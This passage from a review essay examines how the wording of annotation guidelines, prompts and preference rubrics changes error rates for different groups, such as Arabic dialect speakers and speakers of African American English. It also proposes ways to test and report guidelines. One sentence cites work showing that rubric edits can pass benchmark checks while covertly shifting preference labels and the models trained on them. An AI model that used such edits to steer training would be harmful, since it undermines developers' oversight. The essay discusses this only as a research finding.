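Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, come closest to measuring this by group. They collected YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments for sexism against women. GPT-5.6 Terra then labelled 1,347 of the comments under two definitions. The annotators' definition covers expressions that demean women, stereotype them or justify harm to them. The other covers similar treatment of anyone because of their gender.

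The model wrongly flagged an average of 235 comments as sexist with the annotators' definition and 270 with the gender-neutral one. With worked examples in the prompt, the averages were 206 and 238. The model found about the same share of the sexist comments with either definition. The annotators' definition reduced false positives by 25% to 26% among Moroccan comments but did not reduce them among Saudi ones.

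This is direct evidence that a definition can change one group's errors more than another's, but the two definitions differ in scope as well as wording. The human labels counted only sexism against women, so a comment that demeans men became a "false positive" when the model correctly applied the gender-neutral definition. Criticism of men accounted for 22 of the 115 false positives that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined under that definition, and one of the 89 under the annotators' definition. The percentages are also relative changes, so on their own they don't show whether the gap between dialects grew or shrank.

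The difference may not be due to dialect either. The comments came from different videos, and Moroccan users may have criticised men more often. Such differences in content can matter a great deal, since most of the false-positive gap that Wang and Song saw between groups disappeared when every group appeared in the same sentences.

The better definition did not solve the main problem, because GPT-5.6 Terra still flagged religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. It would therefore still have treated people who discuss those subjects unfairly. Across five models, English instructions gave better results than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, even though every comment was in Arabic.

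In the bachelor's thesis *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) tested six definitions of hate speech from laws, platform policies and an academic framework. Two small models labelled 3,634 constructed posts, and Bunovska determined the correct labels separately for each definition. Under the Bulgarian law, for instance, attacks based on gender or sexual orientation do not count as hate speech.

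The models followed that limit poorly. Flan-T5 flagged 66% of the posts outside the Bulgarian definition when its prompt contained no definition, and 54% when it did. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 82% and 77%. Flan-T5 corrected many of its labels on posts about gender, while Qwen's corrections were spread fairly evenly across groups. Bunovska did not test whether these differences were significant.

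Including a definition doesn't always reduce false positives. Adding Meta's policy raised Qwen's false positive rate from 66% to 70%, and Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3 flagged more harmless posts when they added a definition.

Bazaid and Zubiaga and Bunovska examined only the language model's own output. Okpala and Cheng trained classifiers on model-written labels and compared them by dialect, but they added information about the author to the prompt and did not change the definition. No published experiment appears to have reworded a definition of hate speech without changing its meaning and then compared errors across groups.

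### One word between prediction and decision

A team can prompt a model to predict whether people would find a post offensive or to decide whether the post should count as offensive. If the wording is unclear, the model may do one when the team wanted the other. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, studied this distinction in decisions about people, not in labelling.

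In each of their 697 scenarios, two people had identical qualifications but differed in characteristics such as race, gender or class. The models either predicted what would happen to them or decided what should happen. A model can reasonably predict unequal outcomes, because discrimination exists, and still decide on equal ones. The researchers scored each model by subtracting the share of scenarios in which it predicted equal outcomes from the share in which it decided on them. A model that gives equal outcomes in 90% of decisions and 40% of predictions would score 0.50.

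One study used about 120 scenarios to test the effect of single words in a simplified prompt. The prediction question asked what outcome each person was most likely to get in the real world. Removing "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's score from 0.51 to 0.06, meaning the model barely distinguished between how people are treated and how they should be treated. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B fell by 0.16 to 0.28.

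Removing "should" from the decision question changed every model's average score by less than 0.03. The question still described the model as the sole decision maker, so its meaning stayed the same. In the prediction question, removing "likely" left only "in the real world" to mark it as a prediction. A word's effect therefore depends on whether the rest of the prompt already conveys the same meaning, and a team can't identify the important words by looking at each one alone.

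Content moderation was one of the six kinds of scenario, but as in the others, the model decided outcomes for two people whose characteristics it had been given. No one has tested whether removing "likely" from a toxicity prompt would have a similar effect.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that when a prompt required a choice between two equally qualified people, all six models tended to favour whoever came first. The same tendency could affect preference labels, which record the better of two responses.

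### Rubrics for preference labels

Developers train language models on preference labels, which another model often assigns by following a rubric, a set of guidelines for judging responses. Changing the rubric can therefore affect how the trained model answers users.

*RubricOpt* (2026) includes a rare test of this step. The original rubric penalised unsupported claims but left it unclear when a claim could rest on common knowledge. The revision added seven words, including a requirement that common knowledge be "explicitly sourced". Two copies of the same small model then continued training, one with each rubric. On MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, the copy trained with the old rubric fell from 6.93 to 6.42, while the copy trained with the new one fell only to 6.83. The new-rubric copy did slightly worse than the other on a reasoning test. The comparison isolates the effect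 of the rubric text well, though chance variation in training could partly explain differences of this size.

Checking a revised rubric on a standard benchmark may not reveal such effects. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that rubric edits can pass benchmark checks and still shift preference labels on other material, which also shifts the models trained on those labels.

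Models can also react too little to a rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers, so a correct judge would have reversed its verdict. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may be due to badly written criteria.

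Language models seem to have particular trouble with negative criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe a criterion that a response meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked such questions, but then recorded the criterion as met.

Han and Kim mainly tested whether clearer rubrics bring models closer to people. They had five models judge news summaries, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed. Agreement between the judges, measured by alpha, rose from 0.58 to 0.65. When an equal number of other clauses were rewritten instead, it was 0.57. But the judges came no closer to human experts, and on two other datasets neither agreement between the judges nor closeness to experts clearly improved. Claude had no human labels to guide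 its rewriting, so it could resolve an ambiguity with a reading that the experts did not share.

Other edits have had more success. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that representative examples and added context increased agreement between people and models, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that models favour scores listed in certain positions, and that the order of the criteria also changes the results. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) finds that reordering and paraphrasing a rubric causes larger shifts in methods that use the model's raw scores than in methods that adjust the scores afterwards.

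No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of a preference rubric and compared the results for different groups of people. A clause that rewards a "professional tone" would be a good one to test, because Törnberg found that models were far less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English.

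## Ways to write, test and report guidelines

Teams can limit or measure the effects of wording when they write guidelines, collect labels, test the results and publish the dataset. No published study appears to show that any of the practices below makes a model's errors more equal across affected groups. Most of the evidence is about annotator agreement or label accuracy.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | What researchers have measured |
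|---|---|---|
| State whose view annotators should give | Some apply a rule while others give opinions | Agreement |
| Vary the examples | Annotators copy a pattern | Wording of collected text; model accuracy |
| Find and settle ambiguous cases | Guidelines leave borderline items open | Label accuracy |
| Record the clause behind each label | Nobody can check whether annotators followed the guidelines | No experiment in the original proposal |
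| Ask what other people would say | Annotator groups answer differently | Gap between two annotator groups |
| Prompt annotators to recall their own experience | Annotators don't use what they know | Disagreement and average ratings |
| Compare several wordings | One set of labels can't reveal the effect of its own wording | Separate links, in separate studies |

### Writing the instructions

Guidelines should first tell annotators whether to apply a given definition ("Apply this definition even if you disagree with it") or give their own reaction ("Say how the post strikes you"). Without either instruction, annotators may each choose for themselves which kind of label to give. Röttger and colleagues tested this kind of instruction together with detailed criteria, but they measured agreement, not fairness.

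Guideline writers need to check their examples as a set. They can list the words and phrases that recur, as Parmar and colleagues did for their benchmarks, and replace some of the repeats. In hate speech guidelines, writers could also include harmful and harmless posts in each dialect, so that the examples don't associate a dialect with a label. The evidence for varied examples comes from writing tasks, so their effect on hate speech labels is unknown.

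### Finding ambiguous cases before labelling starts

Writers often can't see the gaps in their own guidelines. In a workflow by Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, crowd workers look for the gaps before anyone labels the data:

1. Workers read a draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and search the web for images where the answer is unclear. They give each image a short tag, such as "toy dog".
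2. The person who commissioned the labels decides which of these cases count. Software adds the decisions to the guidelines as examples.
3. Other workers label the data with the expanded guidelines. If the labels are still poor, the team repeats the process.

The search worked better when workers could see what earlier workers had found. Fourteen of the 15 workers who could do so submitted a plausible ambiguous case, compared with nine of the 15 who searched alone. Some finds surprised the researchers. For example, one worker tagged a Chihuahua "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also refers to small breeds.

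To test the guidelines, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions about dogs and gave each two intended meanings, making six tasks. In one task, wolves and foxes counted as dogs, because the labels were supposedly for a model that had to avoid animals. In another, "fake dog" meant an animal that people often mistake for a dog. Nine workers labelled each of 40 images under each version of the guidelines. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the intended meaning. The first column of figures is a simple average over the six tasks.

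| Examples in the guidelines | Six tasks | Wolves count as dogs | "Fake dog" means a similar animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 70.1 | 47.8 |
| Randomly chosen images | 78.1 | 66.4 | 59.0 |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8 | 89.5 | 68.5 |
| Tags for ambiguous cases | 89.3 | 91.0 | 79.0 |
| Ambiguous images with tags | 88.6 | 87.0 | 81.8 |

Ambiguous examples helped more than random ones, and tags alone did better than images alone in all six tasks. A tag such as "cartoon dog" names a kind of case, while a single image may not represent its kind well. Tags might also give people less to copy in writing tasks, but this experiment didn't test that.

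Workers also applied the decisions to cases they had not seen. In the task that counted wolves as dogs, the guidelines ruled out robot dogs but did not mention stuffed toys. Accuracy on stuffed toys still rose from 22% with no example images to 100% with ambiguous ones. On another group of ambiguous images that the guidelines didn't cover, accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. Workers can therefore apply a decision to cases where it doesn't belong. If hate speech guidelines mark one friendly use of a slur as harmless, annotators might excuse hostile uses as well.

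The researchers chose the test images, wrote the intended meanings and settled the ambiguous cases themselves. Some of the test images came from the search for ambiguity, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary images. The experiment measured how well workers followed the researchers' intentions. It did not involve training a model or testing fairness.

A team that wants to use the workflow for fairness has to choose the searchers carefully, because they look for cases that seem unclear to *them*. Someone who misreads "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult may find the sentence clear and never submit it. People who speak the dialect are more likely to notice that others could misread it.

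### Recording the clause behind each label

Two annotators may both label a post "hateful" for different reasons, and one of the reasons may not be in the guidelines. An ordinary dataset keeps only the label. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose that annotators choose the guideline clauses that apply to a post instead of choosing the label. A fixed table then converts the clauses into labels.

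Suppose the guidelines contain four clauses:

| Clause | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Attacks people for belonging to a protected group | Hate speech |
| 2. Threatens violence against such a group | Hate speech |
| 3. Contains vulgar language without an attack | Offensive |
| 4. Quotes abuse in order to criticise it | Neither |

An annotator who reads a post full of swearing about a late train would choose clause 3, which the table maps to "offensive". Annotators never see the right-hand column. If the team later decides that vulgar language is acceptable, it can change one entry in the table instead of relabeling the posts.

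The record would also help in a fairness audit. If annotators flagged 60 harmless posts in African American English (AAE) and cited clause 3 for 45 of them, the team would know to rewrite that clause first.

Ruggeri and colleagues illustrate the method with examples but don't test it in an experiment. Hiding the labels probably changes the task. Annotators who pick clauses resemble the people in Balagopalan's experiment who reported features without judging violations, and whose answers led to more findings of violation. The method could therefore make labels harsher as well as easier to check. But if annotators saw the labels, they could decide on "hate speech" first and then look for a clause to justify it. Ruggeri and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier project on antisemitic tweets, which collected both the label and the relevant part of the definition.

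The second difficulty is that clauses can conflict. A post that quotes an attack on Muslims to condemn it could fit both clause 1 and clause 4. The team needs a rule for which clause prevails, and that rule may affect fairness as much as the clauses themselves.

### Asking about other people, or about the annotator's own life

When annotators' politics or background affect their labels, a team can change the question so that personal views matter less. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' 2024 experiments on this method, called belief elicitation, had 1,590 Democrats and Republicans judge whether statements were arguments and then say how others would judge them. The parties differed less on the second question. An instruction might also help. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), Hube and colleagues found in 2019 that telling workers to consider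 other people's opinions, or to keep their own biases out, reduced the influence of strong opinions.

A smaller gap between annotator groups doesn't mean better labels. Suppose most annotators misread a harmless AAE post as offensive. The few who speak AAE know it is harmless, but when belief elicitation asks them what most people would say, they correctly predict "offensive". Both groups give the same answer, and the post is wrongly labeled offensive. Belief elicitation suits a team that wants to know the common view, but it could do harm when that view is biased.

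In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) take the opposite approach and encourage annotators to draw on their own lives. Before labelling, each person in their main group read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked up to five questions about the person's connection to the subject. Software turned the conversation into a first-person account, which the annotator could reread while labelling. A comparison group labelled the same posts without these steps. In total, 104 people each rated ten of 30 posts on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful".

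Munir and colleagues measured disagreement about each post with Shannon entropy. If *p*ₖ is the share of annotators who choose option *k*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

The entropy of the answers is 0 bits if everyone chooses the same option and about 2.32 bits if the answers divide evenly among five. The average was 1.88 bits in the comparison group and 2.05 bits after the conversation. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066.

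The researchers wanted this increase, and wrote the posts so that readers with different experiences could reasonably understand them differently. One reader may see a remark about migrants as a complaint about public spending, while another sees a familiar coded insult. Annotators who work quickly and consider only the literal words may never record the second reading. Under the descriptive approach, a dataset should include both. A team that wants everyone to apply one rule would consider the same increase a failure.

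Disagreement could also rise because people were pushed in one direction. In the comparison group, 23.2% of ratings were "not harmful" and 9.5% were "clearly harmful". After the conversation, both were 17.3%. If the conversation led some people to guess that the researchers wanted higher harm ratings, their answers would even out the distribution and raise the entropy. Munir and colleagues recognise that guessing could explain the higher ratings and treat the entropy as their main evidence against it, but entropy alone can't rule this out. The posts about gender are better evidence, because their average rating hardly changed (2.94 before, 2.88 after) while their entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so people seem to have moved in both directions.

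The extra disagreement came from people both with and without direct experience of the subject. Average harm ratings rose by 0.40 points among annotators recruited for *not* having the relevant experience, and by 0.28 among those who had it. A wider range of readings therefore doesn't necessarily give more weight to the people a post is about. The conversation may also steer annotators, because a language model chose the questions and wrote the account. The median session took 51.4 minutes with the conversation and 43.8 without it.

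Munir and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. A team that then trained one on majority labels would discard most of the variation in the ratings it had collected.

### Comparing wordings

The design below tests whether a guideline's wording affects some groups more than others. It combines the random assignment of definitions in Wessel's experiment, the model training in Kern's and the matched sentences in Wang and Song's. No published study appears to have carried out all of it.

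1. Write two or more wordings that the team could defend. Keep the screen layout, question order, answer options and pay the same. Compare paraphrases with paraphrases and definitions with definitions, because a paraphrase tests the phrasing and a new definition tests the concept.
2. Select posts by members of each affected group, with plenty of borderline ones. Add pairs of posts that express the same message in two dialects.
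3. Assign annotators to wordings at random. Each annotator sees only one wording and labels posts from every group. A second panel repeats one of the wordings, which shows how much two panels differ by chance.
4. Compare how much the positive rate changes between wordings for each affected group.
5. Train the same kind of model on each set of labels, several times from different random starting points.
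6. Test every model on one reference set whose labels come from neither wording. Compare the groups' false positive rates and the share of offensive posts that each model misses.

In the third step, it matters that each annotator labels posts from both groups. A strict annotator will flag more posts from both, so most of that strictness cancels out when the team subtracts one group's rate from the other's. If some annotators labelled only X's posts and others only Y's, the difference would partly reflect the annotators' personal habits.

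Reviewers who know both the policy and the dialects could label the reference set. If the wordings express different concepts, these reviewers have to apply the one the team wants. The test can then show which wording helps annotators apply that concept more accurately, but not which concept is right.

Suppose wording A calls a post offensive if it insults someone, and wording B calls it offensive if it contains insulting or vulgar words. The policy is about insults to people. The models might have these false positive rates:

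| Training labels | Group X | Group Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
| Wording B | 7% | 16% | 9 points |

Here the choice of wording changes the gap by 6 points. To judge how many posts the team needs to detect such a change, let *S* be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four rates and *d* the change in the gap. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of acceptable posts required from each group is about

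7.84 × *S* / *d*².

With these rates, *S* is 0.338, so the team needs about 740 acceptable posts from each group. For a change of 3 points, the team would need about 2,900, and for a change of 1 point, about 26,500. The formula treats the four rates as independent, but both models judge the same posts, which usually reduces the number needed. Random differences between training runs increase it.

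The reference set may cost more than the training labels. With 3,000 posts and three labels per post, as in Kern's experiment, testing two wordings and repeating one panel takes 27,000 labels, which cost $2,700 at an assumed 10 cents each. If 80% of the reference posts are acceptable, the team needs 925 posts from each of two groups to obtain 740 acceptable ones per group. Three qualified reviewers, at an assumed $1 per post each, would cost $5,550.

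A small team can start with the first four steps and train models only if the labels on individual posts differ more between wordings than between the two panels given the same wording. The overall positive rate is not enough to decide this, because label changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as many did in the study by Arhin and colleagues.

Testing wordings on a language model is even cheaper, but the comparison by Reiter and colleagues suggests that the results may not carry over to people. If a model will do the labelling, the team should test the wordings on that model and use repeated runs instead of the second panel.

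### Wording and other sources of disagreement

Annotators can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the guidelines. In its basic form, the measurement framework of Chew and colleagues assumes that each item has one true label and treats departures from it as error. A second form allows each annotator to have a stable interpretation of an item, so the truth for annotator *i* and item *j* is

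*μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ,

where *μ*ⱼ is the shared interpretation and *δ*ᵢⱼ is that annotator's departure from it. If one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, neither is making a slip.

The researchers propose that annotators review one another's labels to find out which form fits a task. If whether they accept a label depends mostly on the item, some items are confusing for everyone and a single correct answer is plausible. If certain annotators consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, the task probably has several stable interpretations.

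Chew and colleagues applied the framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, explained their answers, and reviewed all the answers two months later. Labels for ambiguous pairs had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, though this figure is partly circular because the researchers used patterns in the annotations to decide which pairs were ambiguous. Yet annotators had 0.68 times the odds of later rejecting their own labels for those pairs. They often stood by an unusual answer, which suggests it was a real interpretation and not a mistake.

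This case study is about disagreement under one set of guidelines. To study wording, a team could extend the framework as follows:

tendency to label a post offensive = post + annotator + wording + (wording × affected group) + noise.

The "wording" term is a shift that affects all posts equally. The term in brackets is any extra shift for one affected group, and it matters most for the fairness gap.

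### Four checks for model annotators

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) names four criteria for survey research that uses generative AI: validity, performance, sensitivity and reliability. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) explains them for uses such as coding open-ended survey answers. The last column of the table applies them to a model that labels toxic posts.

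| Criterion | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do the outputs match the intended concept? | People who know the policy and dialects read a sample of labels |
| Performance | How well does the model do the task? | Compare its error rates with limits set in advance |
| Sensitivity | Do the results hold after reasonable changes? | Reword the prompt or change the model |
| Reliability | Does the same process give the same results again? | Relabel a fixed set of posts every month |

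Rothschild and colleagues put validity first because good performance means little if the model is doing the wrong task. For instance, a model that detects swearing may match most of the toxicity labels in a test set without detecting toxicity. They also advise against relying solely on language models to evaluate other language models.

Reiter's experiment showed that a model can be consistent from run to run and still change its labels when the task design changes, so a team needs to check both reliability and sensitivity.

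Fairness is not one of the four criteria, but the task force recommends watching for changes in how a system treats subgroups, and warns that sensitivity matters most when demographic subgroups are small. A toxicity model could pass all four checks on average and still fail for AAE speakers, who may have written only a small part of the test set. A team can avoid this by running each check separately for each affected group.

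### Publishing the text, its versions and the spread

Readers can judge the wording of guidelines only if they can see it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check how papers from major language-technology conferences described their human annotation. It covered 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers reported how they had recruited annotators. They released the guidelines for only 34.1% and reported annotators' training for 18.7%.

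The 34.1% is approximate, because even human readers often disagreed about whether a paper had made its guidelines available. The figure for the whole field may be lower, since the researchers searched only for papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract. Reporting improved over the period but did not jump after the conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research in 2022.

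Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, compared four older documentation standards, including the widely used *Datasheets for Datasets*, and found that only one, BetterBench, covers the guidelines given to annotators. They also criticise checklists that accept "yes" or "no" as an answer, and propose a scored rubric that people or language models can apply. A dataset with unfair guidelines could still get a high documentation score for making them available.

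A useful release includes the exact question, definitions, rules, examples and answer options, and any decisions annotators received during training. When a model does the annotation, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings and the validation method.

Each label should also carry the version number of the guidelines that the annotator used. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial results, labelled 360 abstracts with "version 1" of its guidelines. After the labels were finished, it made three changes and called the result "version 2". One change clarified how to treat "or" in phrases such as "grade 3 or worse". A team that changes a rule this late has to relabel the affected items or publish both versions with a record of which labels came from which. Otherwise, readers may think that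 annotators followed a rule that did not yet exist.

Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Practitioners interviewed for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of data for self-driving vehicles, wanted to link every batch of labels to a version of the rules. Practitioners in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described client instructions that were incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. In such cases, the client's original document is the wrong one to publish, because the annotators did not work from it.

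*A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) describes one workable way to organize guidelines. Its public repository has a main protocol with the requirements for a valid annotation, separate instructions for AI and for people working with AI, a protocol for reviewing the results, and a file of worked examples. People and AI assistants therefore work from the same core rules, and readers can see where the two sets of instructions differ.

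A team that has tested several wordings should report the range of results as well as the result for the wording it chose. For the invented models above, it might write, "The gap in false positive rates was 3 points with wording A and 9 points with wording B." Reporting only the average of 6 points would hide the fact that the gap was three times as large with wording B. Collecting more posts would not remove this difference. The team should also publish every wording it tried, because otherwise it could make its results look stable by reporting only the wordings that gave similar gaps.

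### Clear rules can still be unfair

More precise guidelines may only make annotators apply one group's view more consistently. Suppose annotators must label every post containing a word from a list of slurs as offensive. They will agree almost perfectly, but will also flag every friendly use of those words among AAE speakers. With a vaguer rule, some annotators might label those uses correctly.

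Pradhan's experiment shows how much depends on who settles the ambiguous cases. When the guidelines had random examples, most of the nine workers usually gave the "wrong" answer on ambiguous images in two of the tasks. These answers were wrong only because the researchers had decided, for example, that wolves counted as dogs. The revised guidelines led workers to adopt the researchers' view. That view may be sensible for a car that has to avoid animals, but the same procedure would work just as well for a team that wanted workers to apply a narrow idea of polite speech.

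One argument for written rules is that people can read them and object. An AAE speaker who sees the list of slurs can point to a word and suggest an exception for friendly use. If annotators are only asked whether a post is "offensive", they may flag the same posts out of habit, and there is no written rule for anyone to challenge. Vague guidelines leave the choice of whose view counts to whoever happens to do the labelling.

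This is a good argument for writing rules down, but it holds only if the rules are public and the team responds to objections. For about two thirds of the tasks in Kunilovskaya's sample, outsiders could not have read the guidelines. Some unfair rules also look harmless, so a team needs to test its guidelines as well as inspect them. For example, a clause about "aggressive tone" doesn't mention dialect, and its effect may become visible only when the team compares labels or false positive rates by group.

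Affected people can also take part before the rules are final. Munir and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which people who stutter helped design guidelines for labelling stuttered speech. Members of a group won't always agree, and a few participants can't speak for everyone. The team writing the guidelines could therefore publish the objections it received along with the rule it adopted, its reasons, and the names or roles of the people who decided.
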